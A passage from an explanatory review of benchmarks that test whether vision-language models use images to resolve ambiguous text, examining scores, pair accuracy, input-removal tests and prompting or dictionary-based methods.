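| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.11 | 23.46 | 34.85 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek-VL-Tiny | 50.12 | 6.77 | 28.61 | 3.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.36 | 9.37 | 26.50 | 7.56 |

DeepSeek-VL-Tiny also mostly gave the same answer for both images, but GPT-4o did not. The square of GPT-4o's item accuracy is 36.2 percent, close to its pair accuracy of 34.96 percent, so getting one image right barely changed its chance of getting the other right. On the polysemy items, such as "standing on the shoulders of giants", it got both images right for 36 percent of the phrases, one right for about 50 percent and neither right for about 13 percent. A model that almost always chose the usual reading would almost never miss both. The image changed GPT-4o's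 answers, but often in the wrong direction or for the wrong phrase.

Distractors lower the score expected from guessing, so some drop is unavoidable. But GPT-4o lost 16 points on items and Idefics3-8B fewer than 3, which suggests that the wrong options misled GPT-4o more. The plain version lists only a few candidate readings, so it overstates the ability of a model that can compare two given meanings but is easily distracted by a third.

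Several of these scores differ between Wang and colleagues' discussion and their results table. The discussion gives GPT-4o an overall item accuracy of 53.91 percent, compared with 60.13 in the table, and InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ 67.03 percent, compared with 63.32. It also ranks MiniCPM-o 2.6 second with 66.48 percent, but in the table that is the model's score on polysemy alone, and its overall score is 53.10. The lower figure for GPT-4o matches the baseline in a separate experiment with a three-step prompt, so it may come from another run. In the table, two models have a higher pair accuracy than item accuracy on the cultural items, which is impossible when every phrase has two images, so the columns were probably swapped.

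Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores are the strongest reason for caution. It came first among 24 models in the earlier version of *MMA* but near the bottom in *MUCAR*, although both benchmarks pair an ambiguous text with images that call for different answers. Differences in the questions are unlikely to explain such a large drop. As on the cultural items, the more likely cause is that many of its replies did not follow the required single-letter format. For the same reason, *MUCAR* is weak evidence that an open model with 8 billion parameters resolves ambiguity better than GPT-4o, especially since proprietary models were well ahead in *MMA*.

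*MUCAR* also gives no human score for its items, though it describes substantial gaps between models and human-level performance. Some of its answers are debatable, such as the one for a working heater, so people might score well below 100 percent.

### When both the text and the picture are ambiguous

In the dual-ambiguity items, unlike the earlier ones, both the picture and the text are ambiguous. In the example of the couple on the boat, the speaker is 70 years old in one version of the text and 35 in the other, and the question is whether the speaker's wife is the woman on the left or the woman on the right. One picture shows an older couple on the left of a cruise deck and a younger couple on the right, so the wife is on the left if the speaker is 70 and on the right if the speaker is 35. The other picture shows an older couple on a riverbank and a younger couple on a boat behind them.

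A model can answer this question by matching the speaker's age to the older or the younger couple, without deciding whether "on the boat" describes where the two couples met or where one of them was. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the deck picture right for the 70-year-old this way. The question therefore doesn't test whether the model used the picture to interpret the sentence.

Models still did badly on these items. With plain options, GPT-4o scored 53.23 percent on items and 21.65 percent on pairs, while InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ scored 54.30 and 25.81 percent. With distractors, GPT-4o's scores fell to 36.29 and 17.53 percent.

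The pair scores are hard to compare with those for the other categories because the groups are larger. For GPT-4o, the 372 items apparently form 97 groups, or nearly four items each. If its answers were independent, a model with GPT-4o's item accuracy would get a whole group right only about 9 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so more than twice as often, so its correct answers were concentrated in certain groups. The scores can't be compared safely between models either. GPT-4o's are multiples of 1/97, LLaVA-OneVision's of 1/71 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's of 1/62, which suggests that Wang and colleagues grouped the items differently for different models.

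Newer models also do worse when more of the inputs are ambiguous. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark of text, images and sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 95.4 percent of items correctly when one input was ambiguous on its own, and 87.8 percent when all three were. People's accuracy fell from 97.8 to 93.6 percent. Every model in the comparison showed a decline, but the exact figures are doubtful because Gemini's scores don't match its reported overall score of 90.4 percent. Its scores for one, two and three ambiguous inputs average about 94 percent when weighted by the number of items of each kind.

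### When the text settles an ambiguous picture

Most of the pictures in the dual-ambiguity items come from *CODIS* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark that reverses the design by keeping the picture and question the same and changing the text. One photograph of a staircase doesn't show whether the photographer was going up or down, so the text says whether the greenery in the picture is above or below the photographer. Another photograph shows falling leaves, and the question is whether it was taken in the first or second half of the year. The answer is the first half if the text places the scene in Australia and the second half if it places it in America.

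Good pictures of this kind are rare. Luo and colleagues rejected many that looked ambiguous at first but turned out not to be. That left 377, and they dropped another 161 because they couldn't write suitable questions or texts for them. The remaining 216 pictures have 706 questions. Models could answer in their own words, and people judged the answers.

GPT-4V, the strongest of the 14 models, scored 56.9 percent on items and 32.3 percent on pairs. No open model exceeded 11.9 percent on pairs. BLIP-2-6.7B scored 46.0 percent on items and 2.3 percent on pairs, and was close to giving the same answer every time. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

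The human scores still show what consistent answers look like. People answered 87.7 percent of items correctly. They got both versions right for 86.2 percent of the pairs, neither for 10.8 percent and exactly one for only 3 percent. If their answers to the two versions had been independent, they would have got both right for about 77 percent of the pairs. Someone who knows that the seasons are reversed in Australia gets both leaf questions right, while someone who has them the wrong way round gets both wrong. GPT-4V got exactly one version right for 49 percent of the pairs. The gap between people's item and pair scores was widest for cultural questions, at 76.4 percent on items and 72.8 on pairs, and people also missed both versions most often there.

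In November 2026, Cecchinato and colleagues tested a more practical version with their robot scenes. They paired each instruction with a short conversation that might clarify it, and the model had to mark the object the speaker meant. The conversation helped greatly when the instruction didn't mention the object, but only a little when it named an object and the room held several of that kind.

Their first task, which asks whether an instruction is ambiguous, illustrates the same point as the paired design. The Japanese model EvoVLM-JP flagged every instruction as ambiguous, including the clear ones, so its 100 percent score on the ambiguous instructions does not show that it can tell the two apart.

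### Larger groups and no list of readings

The newest models in any of these tests are Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, not successors such as the GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon that Vankadaru and DuTell tried on edited pictures. Current models may well do better. A benchmark published in October 2026 indicates where there was still room to improve.

Kang and colleagues arranged their 327 items in 86 groups of two, three, four or eight. Within a group, one input changes at a time, and a model passes a group only if it answers every item correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4 percent on items and 71.2 percent on groups. People, who answered a sample of 100 items, scored 95.1 and 91.6 percent, so the model trailed them by about 5 points on items and 20 on groups.

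Some of that growth is simple arithmetic. Groups had 3.8 items on average, so if answers were independent, Gemini would get about 68 percent of groups right and people about 83 percent. Gemini scored only slightly above that estimate, but people scored well above theirs, so human mistakes were again concentrated in a few groups. Kang and colleagues also report that as groups grew from two items to eight, item accuracy fell only from 70.5 to 68.0 percent, but group accuracy fell from 51.8 to 8.9 percent. They attribute this to models failing to apply one rule consistently. However, independent answers at 68 percent accuracy would all be right in a group of eight less than 5 percent of the time, so the drop by itself is what one would expect from a model that gets about two-thirds of items right.

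When Kang and colleagues removed the answer options and asked the models to reply in their own words, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 90.4 to 18.4 percent on items and from 71.2 to 4.6 percent on groups. People's scores fell only from 95.1 to 88.4 percent on items and from 91.6 to 79.2 percent on groups. Two other models graded the replies, and a strict grader could have marked reasonable answers wrong because they were worded differently. This probably explains only part of Gemini's drop, because most of the people's free answers were marked correct.

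The good scores in the structure benchmark come from multiple-choice questions. Lee and colleagues chose this format because automatic comparison of free answers depends heavily on the tool that does the comparing. But the answer options include the unusual reading, and a model doesn't get those options when someone writes "a horse and a bird flying" under a picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 88.9 percent therefore measures how well it picks between readings that are already written down. In ordinary use, it would first have to come up with the unusual reading itself.

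## What happens when the image, the text or the key word is removed

Removing the answer options lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 72 points. Researchers also remove the image, the sentence or single words to find out which of them a model's answers depend on. The results are easy to misread, because a model can score low by sensibly refusing to guess, or high by using clues in the remaining input.

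For a phrase with two images, simple arithmetic limits the score without the image. The two questions about the phrase become the same question, so a consistent model gets one of them right if it chooses either reading and neither if it chooses anything else. Hence

item accuracy without the image = (1 − d) / 2

where d is the share of phrases for which the model chooses neither reading. The maximum is 50 percent, however good the model is, and pair accuracy is always zero. A score far below 50 percent doesn't mean that the model fell back on the usual reading, because that would earn the full 50.

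### Why some models scored zero

Wang and colleagues retested four open models after removing the image, the ambiguous sentence or the question. The table gives item accuracy in percent, with blank cells where they show a result only in a chart.

| | Full input | No image | No sentence | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.84 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 55.58 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ | 60.20 | | 8.38 | 21.41 |
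| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 57.44 | | 4.63 | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.72 | 3.42 | 12.57 | |

The full-input scores come from the harder version of the test, which includes distractors. They apparently cover only the 906 items outside the dual-ambiguity category, since removing the dual-ambiguity items from the overall scores for InternVL2.5, MiniCPM-o and Qwen2.5-VL gives exactly the figures in the table.

Random guessing among five options, the most the prompt allows, would score 20 percent. LLaVA-OneVision scored zero without the image, so it never chose either reading, and by the formula Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose neither for about 93 percent of phrases. It is unclear what the models chose instead, because Wang and colleagues never state what the distractors are, and their worked examples list only the two readings.

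With the picture, LLaVA-OneVision chose the right reading 64 percent of the time. Without it, the model scored zero because it chose neither reading for any phrase. One of the distractors probably means "cannot tell", since the model chose distractors much more often when the picture was missing. If so, the zero would reflect correct answers that the scoring marked wrong, because Wang and colleagues wrote the items so that nobody could settle the meaning without the picture.

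The models may also have replied without choosing a letter, for instance by asking for the picture. MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused to answer even some complete questions. A scoring mistake is possible too. In one published example, which asks whether a thief or the man who saw the thief was at a bank, the ticks and crosses for one picture contradict the answer key. It is hard to believe that the distractors were plausible but false third readings, although this would fit Wang and colleagues' description of them as confusing alternatives. The models would then have had to choose a false reading over both genuine ones for every phrase.

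The task was designed to require the image, so no model could have avoided the drop in score that Wang and colleagues say highlights the image's essential role. The experiment could have revealed something about the models if it had counted declined answers separately from wrong readings.

Removing the sentence is more informative, because the two questions about a phrase still have different pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 12.57 percent of items and 7.06 percent of pairs right, so more than half of its correct answers came from phrases it got right with both pictures. If its answers had been independent, it would have gotten less than 2 percent of pairs right. For these phrases, the picture and the question were apparently enough to find the right answer.

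In one item, the sentence is "There are many 杜鹃 on the mountain", and the question is whether the Chinese word 杜鹃, which means both "cuckoo" and "azalea", refers to a plant or an animal. One picture shows a hillside of pink flowers, and the other shows a line of poetry in which the bird cries. A model can answer the question from either picture without the sentence.

Removing the question affected LLaVA-OneVision less, lowering its score by only 8 points. The options often imply the question. For example, someone who reads "The chicken is ready to eat" above the options "chicken" and "chicken feed" can work out that the question is what will be eaten. InternVL2.5 lost 39 points in the same test, and the published results don't explain why.

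### Does every input matter?

Kang and colleagues tested a fuller set of removals on their benchmark of text, images and sound, and also gave the reduced questions to people. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for people are below, in percent. As before, a group counts as correct only if every answer in it is right.

| What remains beside the question and options | Gemini, item | People, item | Gemini, group | People, group |
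|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image and sound | 90.4 | 95.1 | 71.2 | 91.6 |
| Text and sound (no image) | 87.1 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 70.5 |
| Text and image (no sound) | 82.9 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 60.7 |
| Image and sound (no text) | 55.4 | 46.7 | 16.4 | 22.9 |
| Text only | 85.7 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 18.2 |
| Image only | 46.2 | 38.6 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
| Sound only | 33.5 | 35.2 | 3.7 | 11.8 |
| Nothing | 29.1 | 24.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

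The benchmark requires that a fair item leave at least two options plausible when any input is missing. If those options were equally likely, nobody could average more than 50 percent on items without the image, or get all four questions in a group right more than about 6 percent of the time. People got 72.5 percent of items and 70.5 percent of groups right.

In some groups of questions, only the picture changes from one question to the next. Without the pictures those questions are identical, so a person who gives them all the same answer cannot get the whole group right. Barring lucky guesses, something other than the picture changed in about 70 percent of the groups that people answered, and they could follow the change from the text and sound alone.

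Two groups of Kang and colleagues' examples show how a question can be answered without the picture. In one, the text is "It's for you", the picture shows a living room with a phone on the table, and the sound is either a telephone or a doorbell. The question is what kind of call is coming in. Anyone who hears the doorbell can answer without seeing the picture. In the other, the text is "We need to evacuate now" and the picture always shows people walking calmly along a hallway. A siren or faint beeps distinguish a real emergency from a fire drill.

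The items may still technically meet the condition, because it doesn't depend on how likely each option is. When the sound is a ringtone, "doorbell" is still possible in some far-fetched scene, but few listeners would choose it.

Memory could also have raised the human scores. Three raters answered the sample of 100 items, and Kang and colleagues don't say whether the same person saw the complete item before the version without its picture. The text-only row suggests that any such effect was small, because raters who remembered the pictures and sounds would have done well there too, but they got only 41.8 percent of items right.

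Kang and colleagues interpret high scores with an input missing as evidence of shortcuts, not as evidence that the input is unnecessary. For the image, the human results count against that interpretation. Despite the claim that every picture matters, people got 70.5 percent of groups right without pictures, compared with Gemini's 57.2 percent, so at least part of Gemini's score came from ordinary inference from the text and sound. The item scores fit Kang and colleagues' view better, since removing the picture lowered people's scores by 23 points and Gemini's by only 3.

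Some answer keys are also doubtful. In one example, the sentence is "My brother just got home", the picture shows a child opening a door, and the question is how old the brother is. When an adult speaks the sentence, the official answer is "child", on the grounds that listeners reinterpret "my brother" as the speaker's son. Few listeners would do that, so the sensible answer "adult" is marked wrong.

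Kang and colleagues describe one answer per question and 86 groups, so a group score has to correspond to a whole number of groups. But the reported score of 71.2 percent corresponds to 61.2 groups. They must have averaged or weighted the results in a way they don't describe, so only large differences in the table deserve much trust.

### Answering with no image attached

People score higher than Gemini on the full items, but Gemini scores higher when only the text is left, and the gap between them is largest there. Gemini answered 85.7 percent of items correctly without the picture or sound, less than 5 points below its full score, while people fell from 95.1 to 41.8 percent. Adding the picture to the text raised people's item accuracy to 68.3 percent but slightly lowered Gemini's, to 82.9 percent.

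Gemini scored only 29.1 percent when given only the question and the options, against 24.3 percent for guessing, so the clues to the answer in the text must come from the sentences. Gemini also got 42.6 percent of groups right from text alone. Kang and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so the wording must have differed from question to question in at least roughly 43 percent of the groups.

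That still doesn't explain why people did so much worse with the same words. Caution may be part of the reason. The models' prompt stated that exactly one option was correct, which encourages guessing. Some items include an option such as "cannot tell" or "the time is still unknown", and a careful person without the picture and sound may well choose it. That answer would be scored as an error, as may have happened with LLaVA-OneVision.

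Models may also answer correctly without resolving the ambiguity, by using regularities that people don't notice. In the sarcasm test described earlier, a simple classifier could tell the captions apart by style, without any images. Five annotators wrote all of Kang and colleagues' items, and a model that has read many test questions may be good at guessing which answer a question writer had in mind.

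Models that receive no image can therefore behave in opposite ways. LLaVA-OneVision never chose a reading, while Gemini nearly always chose one and was usually marked right. Which behaviour is better depends on how often the usual reading is correct. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of people who write "I'm going to the bank" mean money, answering "money" without a picture would score 0.6 points on average. On a paired benchmark, where the two readings are equally common, it would average zero. A model that answers without a picture may therefore give good advice in ordinary conversation and still fail a benchmark. In either case, if it never mentions the missing picture, the user gets no warning.

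Removing the answer options instead of the picture produced the largest difference between Gemini and people. Gemini got 4.6 percent of groups right, and people got 79.2 percent. The grading accounts for some of that difference. Two models judged the answers, and GPT-5.1 accepted 24.1 percent of Gemini's usable answers while Claude 4.5 accepted 12.7 percent. The prompt also invited models to say when the evidence was insufficient or ambiguous, but models that did so got no credit.

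Without answer options, Gemini's group accuracy rose from 4.6 percent with text, sound and image to 8.1 percent with text alone, 10.7 percent without the sound and 12.4 percent without the image. All 14 models show the same pattern, while people's scores fell from 79.2 percent to 6.3, 36.1 and 44.9 percent in the same conditions. Either the extra inputs made the models' free answers worse, or Kang and colleagues computed the scores differently across conditions. This makes the 4.6 percent figure hard to interpret. The gap between models and people is too wide for either explanation to close, but its exact size is uncertain.

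### A description instead of the picture

Replacing an image with words tests whether a model's difficulty lies in seeing, because a good description should help if it does. Kang and colleagues' annotators wrote a literal description of each scene, covering its objects, people, positions and gestures but not the answer. People scored 72.5 percent without the picture, 90.5 percent with the description instead, and 95.1 percent with the picture itself.

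Gemini 3 Pro gained nothing from the descriptions. It scored 89.2 percent with the pictures, 86.1 without them and 85.4 with descriptions in their place. When descriptions replaced both the picture and the sound, it scored 79.8 percent, below its 83.9 with text alone. GPT-4o also fell, from 69.7 percent with text alone to 65.7 with both descriptions. The differences between these model scores are small, but the contrast with people is large. The models already had an answer from the sentence, and further evidence in plain words didn't improve it, so better vision alone would probably not fix the problem.

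Captions did help in an earlier test, though less than pictures. Nam, Ahn and colleagues studied indirect requests in *VAGUE* (ICCV 2025). "Looks like you're planning a party for the neighborhood squirrels" can be a way of asking someone to close a cereal box. In a different scene, the same words might be a request to hand out envelopes to the squirrels. The benchmark has 1,677 images, 1,144 from film scenes and 533 from videos people recorded with wearable cameras. GPT-4o drafted the requests, and human raters filtered them.

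Each item has one correct option and three wrong ones, and each wrong option represents a particular mistake. In one scene, a speaker asks "did someone forget to pay the electricity bill?" and wants a lamp adjusted so that it lights the dining table. One wrong option, checking for billing errors, takes the words literally. The other two are opening curtains that are not in the room and checking a candle that belongs to a different scene. A model that picks either of these has probably hallucinated the object.

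Nam and colleagues compared language models given only the text, language models given the text and a caption of the image, and vision-language models given the image itself. Accuracy rose in that order, so the image provided something that a short caption left out. All of the models were much less accurate than people, and when they erred, they usually chose the option that takes the situation at face value. The researchers infer that the models perceive the images but do not reason well with them.

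Choosing the billing option is weak evidence for that inference, because a model that never noticed the lamp would choose it too. A follow-up question about what is on the table would distinguish a model that noticed the lamp from one that didn't. Each request also comes with only one image, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would change its answer if the scene changed.

Chung, Lim and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier version of the same experiment with puns in *Can visual language models resolve textual ambiguity with visual cues?* They collected 1,000 English puns, such as "A baseball player was a thief. He was always trying to steal," and used an image generator to draw a picture showing both meanings of each one. In the simplest task, a model had to find the words that make the pun. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 500 puns whose two meanings share a spelling.

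| | Text only | With the picture or a caption of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the picture | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| GPT-4, with a caption | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA, with the picture | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna, with a caption | 69.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-VL, with the picture | 43.8 | 63.6 |

The picture helped most where the text-only score was lowest. GPT-4 could already find nearly every pun from the text alone, so it had little left to gain, and its 2-point gain doesn't mean that it ignored the picture. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, but in any removal test, a small effect can mean either that the model didn't use the input or that it didn't need it.

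In a harder task from the same study, the model received a translation that kept only one meaning of the pun and had to recreate the English original. With French translations, GPT-4 scored 68.5 when the translation kept the more common meaning and 75.9 when it kept the rarer one, apparently because the rare meaning was harder to supply. Adding a caption of the picture raised the first score by 4.9 points and the second by only 1.9, so it helped more when the rare meaning was missing. With German translations, the gains were almost equal, at 3.4 and 3.2 points. Chung and colleagues used GPT-4 itself to decide which meaning was more common, and its choices agreed with human data 78 percent of the time.

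### Hiding the verb

A removal test can also take away only the ambiguous word. Kwon, DG and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this with verbs. In their benchmark, a model reads a caption containing a verb with several senses, such as "serve", which can mean bringing food or putting a ball into play. It then chooses the right image from ten, so guessing scores 10 percent. The wrong images show other senses of the same verb where enough exist, and unrelated scenes otherwise.

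The captions come from MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs captioned by people. At first, the correct image was the photograph that each caption describes, and CLIP, Gemma3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol all scored about 92 percent. Kwon and colleagues then replaced the verb phrase with something generic, such as "doing something", and the scores barely changed.

The original photograph shows the objects, people and setting mentioned in its caption, so a model can find it without knowing what the verb means. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the correct photograph with a different one that shows the same sense of the verb. For a caption about a man serving a tennis ball on a clay court, the right answer might become a woman serving on a grass court or a player serving in another sport. The table gives the percentage of first choices that were correct.

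| | Original photograph | Original, verb hidden | Swapped photograph | Swapped, verb hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.7 | 90.7 | 43.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92.0 | 91.2 | 74.3 | 41.3 |

The swap revealed differences between three models that had looked equal. CLIP's score fell 48 points and then hardly depended on the verb, since hiding the verb lowered it by only 3.4 more. Hiding the verb lowered Gemma3-12B's score by 18.2 points and GPT-5.6-Sol's by 33.0. With the verb hidden, all three scored about 41 percent, so a model could gain about 59 points by understanding the verb. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 56 percent of those points, Gemma3-12B 31 percent and CLIP about 6 percent.

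GPT-5.6-Sol used the verb when it had to, while CLIP largely did not. Hiding only the verb in the original test would have suggested that none of the models used it. Similarly, if removing the picture doesn't change how a model interprets an ambiguous phrase, the item may not have required the picture. Only a test in which the right answer depends on the picture can show whether the model can use it.

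With the verb hidden, accuracy is still 41 percent, four times the guessing rate, probably because of the rest of the caption. A caption about a man "doing something" with a tennis racket points to pictures of tennis, even when the correct photograph shows a different court and player. Some of the ten images are also easy to rule out because they show unrelated scenes. In one-to-one comparisons, Gemma3-12B chose a picture of another sense of the verb over the correct one 26.4 percent of the time, but chose an unrelated picture only 11.6 percent of the time.

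Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the swap is not fully controlled, because it changes the objects, the people and the scene at once. A model may lose points because it doesn't understand the verb, or because it gives too much weight to the nouns and picks a wrong photograph that matches more of the caption's other words. Swapping one element at a time would distinguish these two causes.

People can do the swapped task. Three annotators worked through 200 items, and at least two of them chose the same image in 193. That image was the intended one in 91.2 percent of the 193, or 88 percent of all 200. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 74.3 percent on the full set of 1,264 items, roughly 14 points below the annotators' 88 percent. The newer GPT-6-Sol scored 70.4 percent, though Kwon and colleagues did not run it with the verb hidden.

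Larger models did not always score higher either. InternVL3.5 with 2 billion parameters scored 67.2 percent on the swapped photographs, ahead of both the 8-billion-parameter version, at 59.5 percent, and Gemma3-12B. On the benchmark's noun items, which ask for the right sense of words such as "mortar", the smaller InternVL scored lowest of the generative models, at 55.1 percent. A model that picks the right sense of a noun may therefore not be good at verbs, which fits the earlier finding that models do better when recognising one object is enough to settle the meaning.

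## Ways to improve the reading: prompts, definitions and questions to the user

Models that choose well between two readings written out for them often fail to come up with the unusual one themselves. The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to look for other readings before answering.

### Naming the ambiguity first

Wang and colleagues split the work into three requests to the same model, illustrated with the text "666" beside a picture of the Forbidden City. The detection request contains the task, question, text and picture, with an instruction to identify any ambiguity and explain why it matters. Ideally, the model would reply that "666" can be Chinese internet praise, which makes the answer positive, or the biblical number of the beast, which makes it negative. The evidence request contains the same inputs and this explanation, with an instruction to find anything in the inputs that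 could resolve the ambiguity. In this example, the palace suggests the Chinese meaning. The final request contains the inputs and the evidence, from which the model reasons to "positive".

Write M for the model, D for the task description, Q for the question, X for the text and picture, and T₁ to T₃ for the three instructions:

- A = M(D, Q, X, T₁)
- E = M(D, Q, X, A, T₂)
- R = M(D, Q, X, E, T₃)

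The final request includes the evidence E but not the explanation A. If the model's evidence mentions only the sense it already favours, the final request doesn't mention the other sense. Wang and colleagues also describe a single prompt with all three instructions, which avoids the problem because everything the model has written stays in its context.

They compared the method with three other prompts on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, using their own benchmark, *MMA* and *CODIS*. *CODIS* varies the text instead of the picture. The scores are percentages.

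| Prompt | MUCAR, item | MUCAR, pair | CODIS, item | CODIS, pair | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 53.91 | 32.35 | 59.49 | 36.26 | 72 |
| Ordinary step-by-step | 56.41 | 28.57 | 60.76 | 36.81 | 68 |
| Prompt designed for CODIS | 56.96 | 28.29 | 60.30 | 36.80 | 71 |
| Three steps | 66.78 | 44.87 | 63.46 | 42.49 | 84 |

On *MUCAR*, the gain in pair accuracy corresponds to about 55 more phrases out of 439, which is too many to attribute to chance. The 439 are apparently all the phrases outside the dual-ambiguity category. The gain on *CODIS* is about half as large. Wang and colleagues also give combined scores, but the combined item accuracy for step-by-step prompting, 52.44 percent, is lower than the method's score on every benchmark in the table, so only the separate columns are usable.

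Ordinary step-by-step prompting raised item accuracy but lowered pair accuracy on *MUCAR*, and raised both slightly on *CODIS*. For phrases with two images, the *MUCAR* figures imply that GPT-4o got neither image right for 16 percent of phrases with this prompting and 25 percent without it, and exactly one right for 56 percent with it and 43 percent without it. With two options, getting exactly one image right means giving the same answer for both, so reasoning seems to have made the model choose the same reading more often without making its choice depend more on the image.

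The published transcripts, which come from smaller models, suggest that reasoning before answering helps when the model starts from the picture rather than the sentence. In the item about whether 杜鹃 means a cuckoo or an azalea, one picture shows a line of poetry. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "plant" when it replied directly. When it reasoned first, it quoted the verse, wrote that in Chinese culture the word usually means the bird, and correctly chose "animal". In the immersion heater item, the same model was right when it replied directly, but when it reasoned first, it began by writing out the usual translation and got the answer wrong. Asking the model to name the ambiguity first should make this mistake less common, because the model has to look for another reading before it commits to a translation.

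### Is the prompt just a hint about the test?

Every item in *MUCAR* is ambiguous. A prompt to look for an ambiguity therefore gives the model correct information about the test that a user's ordinary message would not contain.

Letting the model write before it answers does not explain the gain over step-by-step prompting. Both methods do this, yet their pair accuracy on *MUCAR* differs by 16 points. The difference must come from the mention of ambiguity, the request for evidence, the division into separate steps, or some mixture, and none of the four prompts separates these. A prompt with only "this sentence has two readings, so use the picture to choose" would test the mention of ambiguity without the other two features. If it recovered most of the gain, those features would be adding little.

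The hint probably explains a good part of the gain. In the transcripts, InternVL2.5 never produces the second reading of the heater sentence, and an instruction to search for one targets that failure. The gain would still be useful, since a developer can put the same instruction in front of every user's message. But the model would then also receive it with clear sentences, and might find double meanings in them. Wang and colleagues' table has no clear sentences, so it cannot show how often that happens. Tests of whether models can recognise ambiguous questions, described below, suggest that the risk is real.

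### Dictionary senses and visual checks

A model can only name a second meaning if it knows one. Kwon and colleagues, whose verb test the previous section described, supply the meanings from outside in a method called gloss-augmented reasoning. A gloss is a short dictionary definition. The method needs no training and works in stages:

1. Look up the target word in BabelNet, a database that merges the WordNet dictionary with Wikipedia, and collect the definitions of all its senses. The nouns in their test have about 28 senses each.
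2. Give a language model the word, its context and those definitions, and have it write one sentence defining the intended sense. For "mortar construction", it defines mortar as a paste that hardens and binds building blocks.
3. Expand the sentence with details that a picture could show, such as shape, material or action.
4. Turn the result into up to three yes/no questions, about the object, its visible attributes, and its state or action.
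5. Put each question to a vision-language model with each candidate image, and average the probabilities of "yes".

If Q is the set of questions and p(yes | c, i) is the probability of "yes" to question c about image i, the score of an image is

R(i) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ_c p(yes | c, i)

and the highest score wins. The probability comes from the model's own weights for its next word, with "yes" and "no" scaled to add up to one.

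In one of their failures, averaging the scores from three questions selected the wrong picture. The caption describes a young man ready to fly an orange kite, and the right picture shows a person sending a light object into the air. The definition of "fly" was about moving through the air unaided, and the three questions were whether the picture showed a bird or animal, feathers or wings, and an object flying. The right picture scored 0.0000, 0.0004 and 0.9948, an average of 0.3317. A picture of a dog beside a kitesurfer won with scores of 0.9975, 0.0000 and 0.0001, an average of 0.3325, because the dog counted as the animal.

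Kwon and colleagues also tried dropping the questions and asking only how well each image fitted the expanded definition. They tried a fused version too, which scores each image by adding 1 / (60 + rank) from each of the two rankings. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Gemma3-12B ranked the right image first out of ten.

| | Nouns | Verbs (swapped photographs) | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
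| Original phrase | 75.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Definition written without a dictionary | 75.8 | 63.2 | 59.5 |
| Definition written from dictionary senses | 79.9 | 67.2 | 64.6 |
| Visual checks | 78.6 | 71.7 | 56.7 |
| Definition and checks fused | 81.2 | 69.8 | 62.7 |

The fused method answered about 26 more of the 463 noun items correctly. That brings a 12-billion-parameter open model close to GPT-5.6-Sol, which scored 83.8 percent without any help. Definitions that the model wrote without the dictionary, from its own knowledge, barely improved accuracy on nouns and reduced it on named entities. Two people checked 150 of the definitions written with the dictionary and judged about 92 percent plausible. In the bad ones, the model picked the wrong sense at the start and built the rest of the definition on it. For "Kirchner speaking to the Mexican Senate", for example, it defined Kirchner as a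 German expressionist painter.

### Why the checks failed on names

Visual checks raised accuracy on verbs by 12 points but lowered it on named entities by 6. Kwon and colleagues examined by hand 50 errors each for named entities, verbs and nouns. Questions that fit both the right image and a wrong one caused 76 percent of the errors on named entities, 48 percent on verbs and 32 percent on nouns.

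The Su-27, a Russian fighter, is a typical case. Its definition correctly called it a twin-engine fighter aircraft designed by Sukhoi, but the questions made from it were whether the image shows a fighter jet and whether the aircraft is grey. Both are true of a Su-27 and of an American F-16, and the F-16 scored higher, 0.9991 to 0.9989. The number of engines would have separated them, since the F-16 has one, but the step that writes the questions left it out. That step never receives the other candidates, so it cannot select the details that distinguish them. Kwon and colleagues suggest writing questions that contrast the candidates, which seems the obvious fix.

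Some errors had other causes. For "lift surgery", the definition described a facelift, but the questions were about cranes and heavy objects, and an image of a helicopter lifting vehicles ranked above one of an operating theatre. Better questions would not fix another error, in which the model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.99 when asked whether a sign identified Stobhill Hospital, although the sign read "Moorgreen Hospital".

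The checks are also slow. In a trial on the noun set, they took 2,311 seconds, about 3.7 times as long as scoring the images directly (627 seconds). Using an expanded definition took 796 seconds. Most of the extra time is spent on the images, because each of the ten candidates needs up to three answers instead of one.

These results apply only indirectly to a phrase whose meaning depends on the picture. In Kwon and colleagues' task, the words determine the sense, and the model looks for a matching image. The definition-writing stage never receives an image, so for "I'm going to the bank" it would presumably describe a financial institution and commit the model to the usual reading. The method would instead have to write a definition and a few questions for each sense and apply them all to the one picture. Two senses with three questions each would need only six answers, and the questions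 should discriminate well because a riverbank and a bank branch look nothing alike. The method would help less with "a horse and a bird flying", because no dictionary lists the two readings.

### Training on contrasting images

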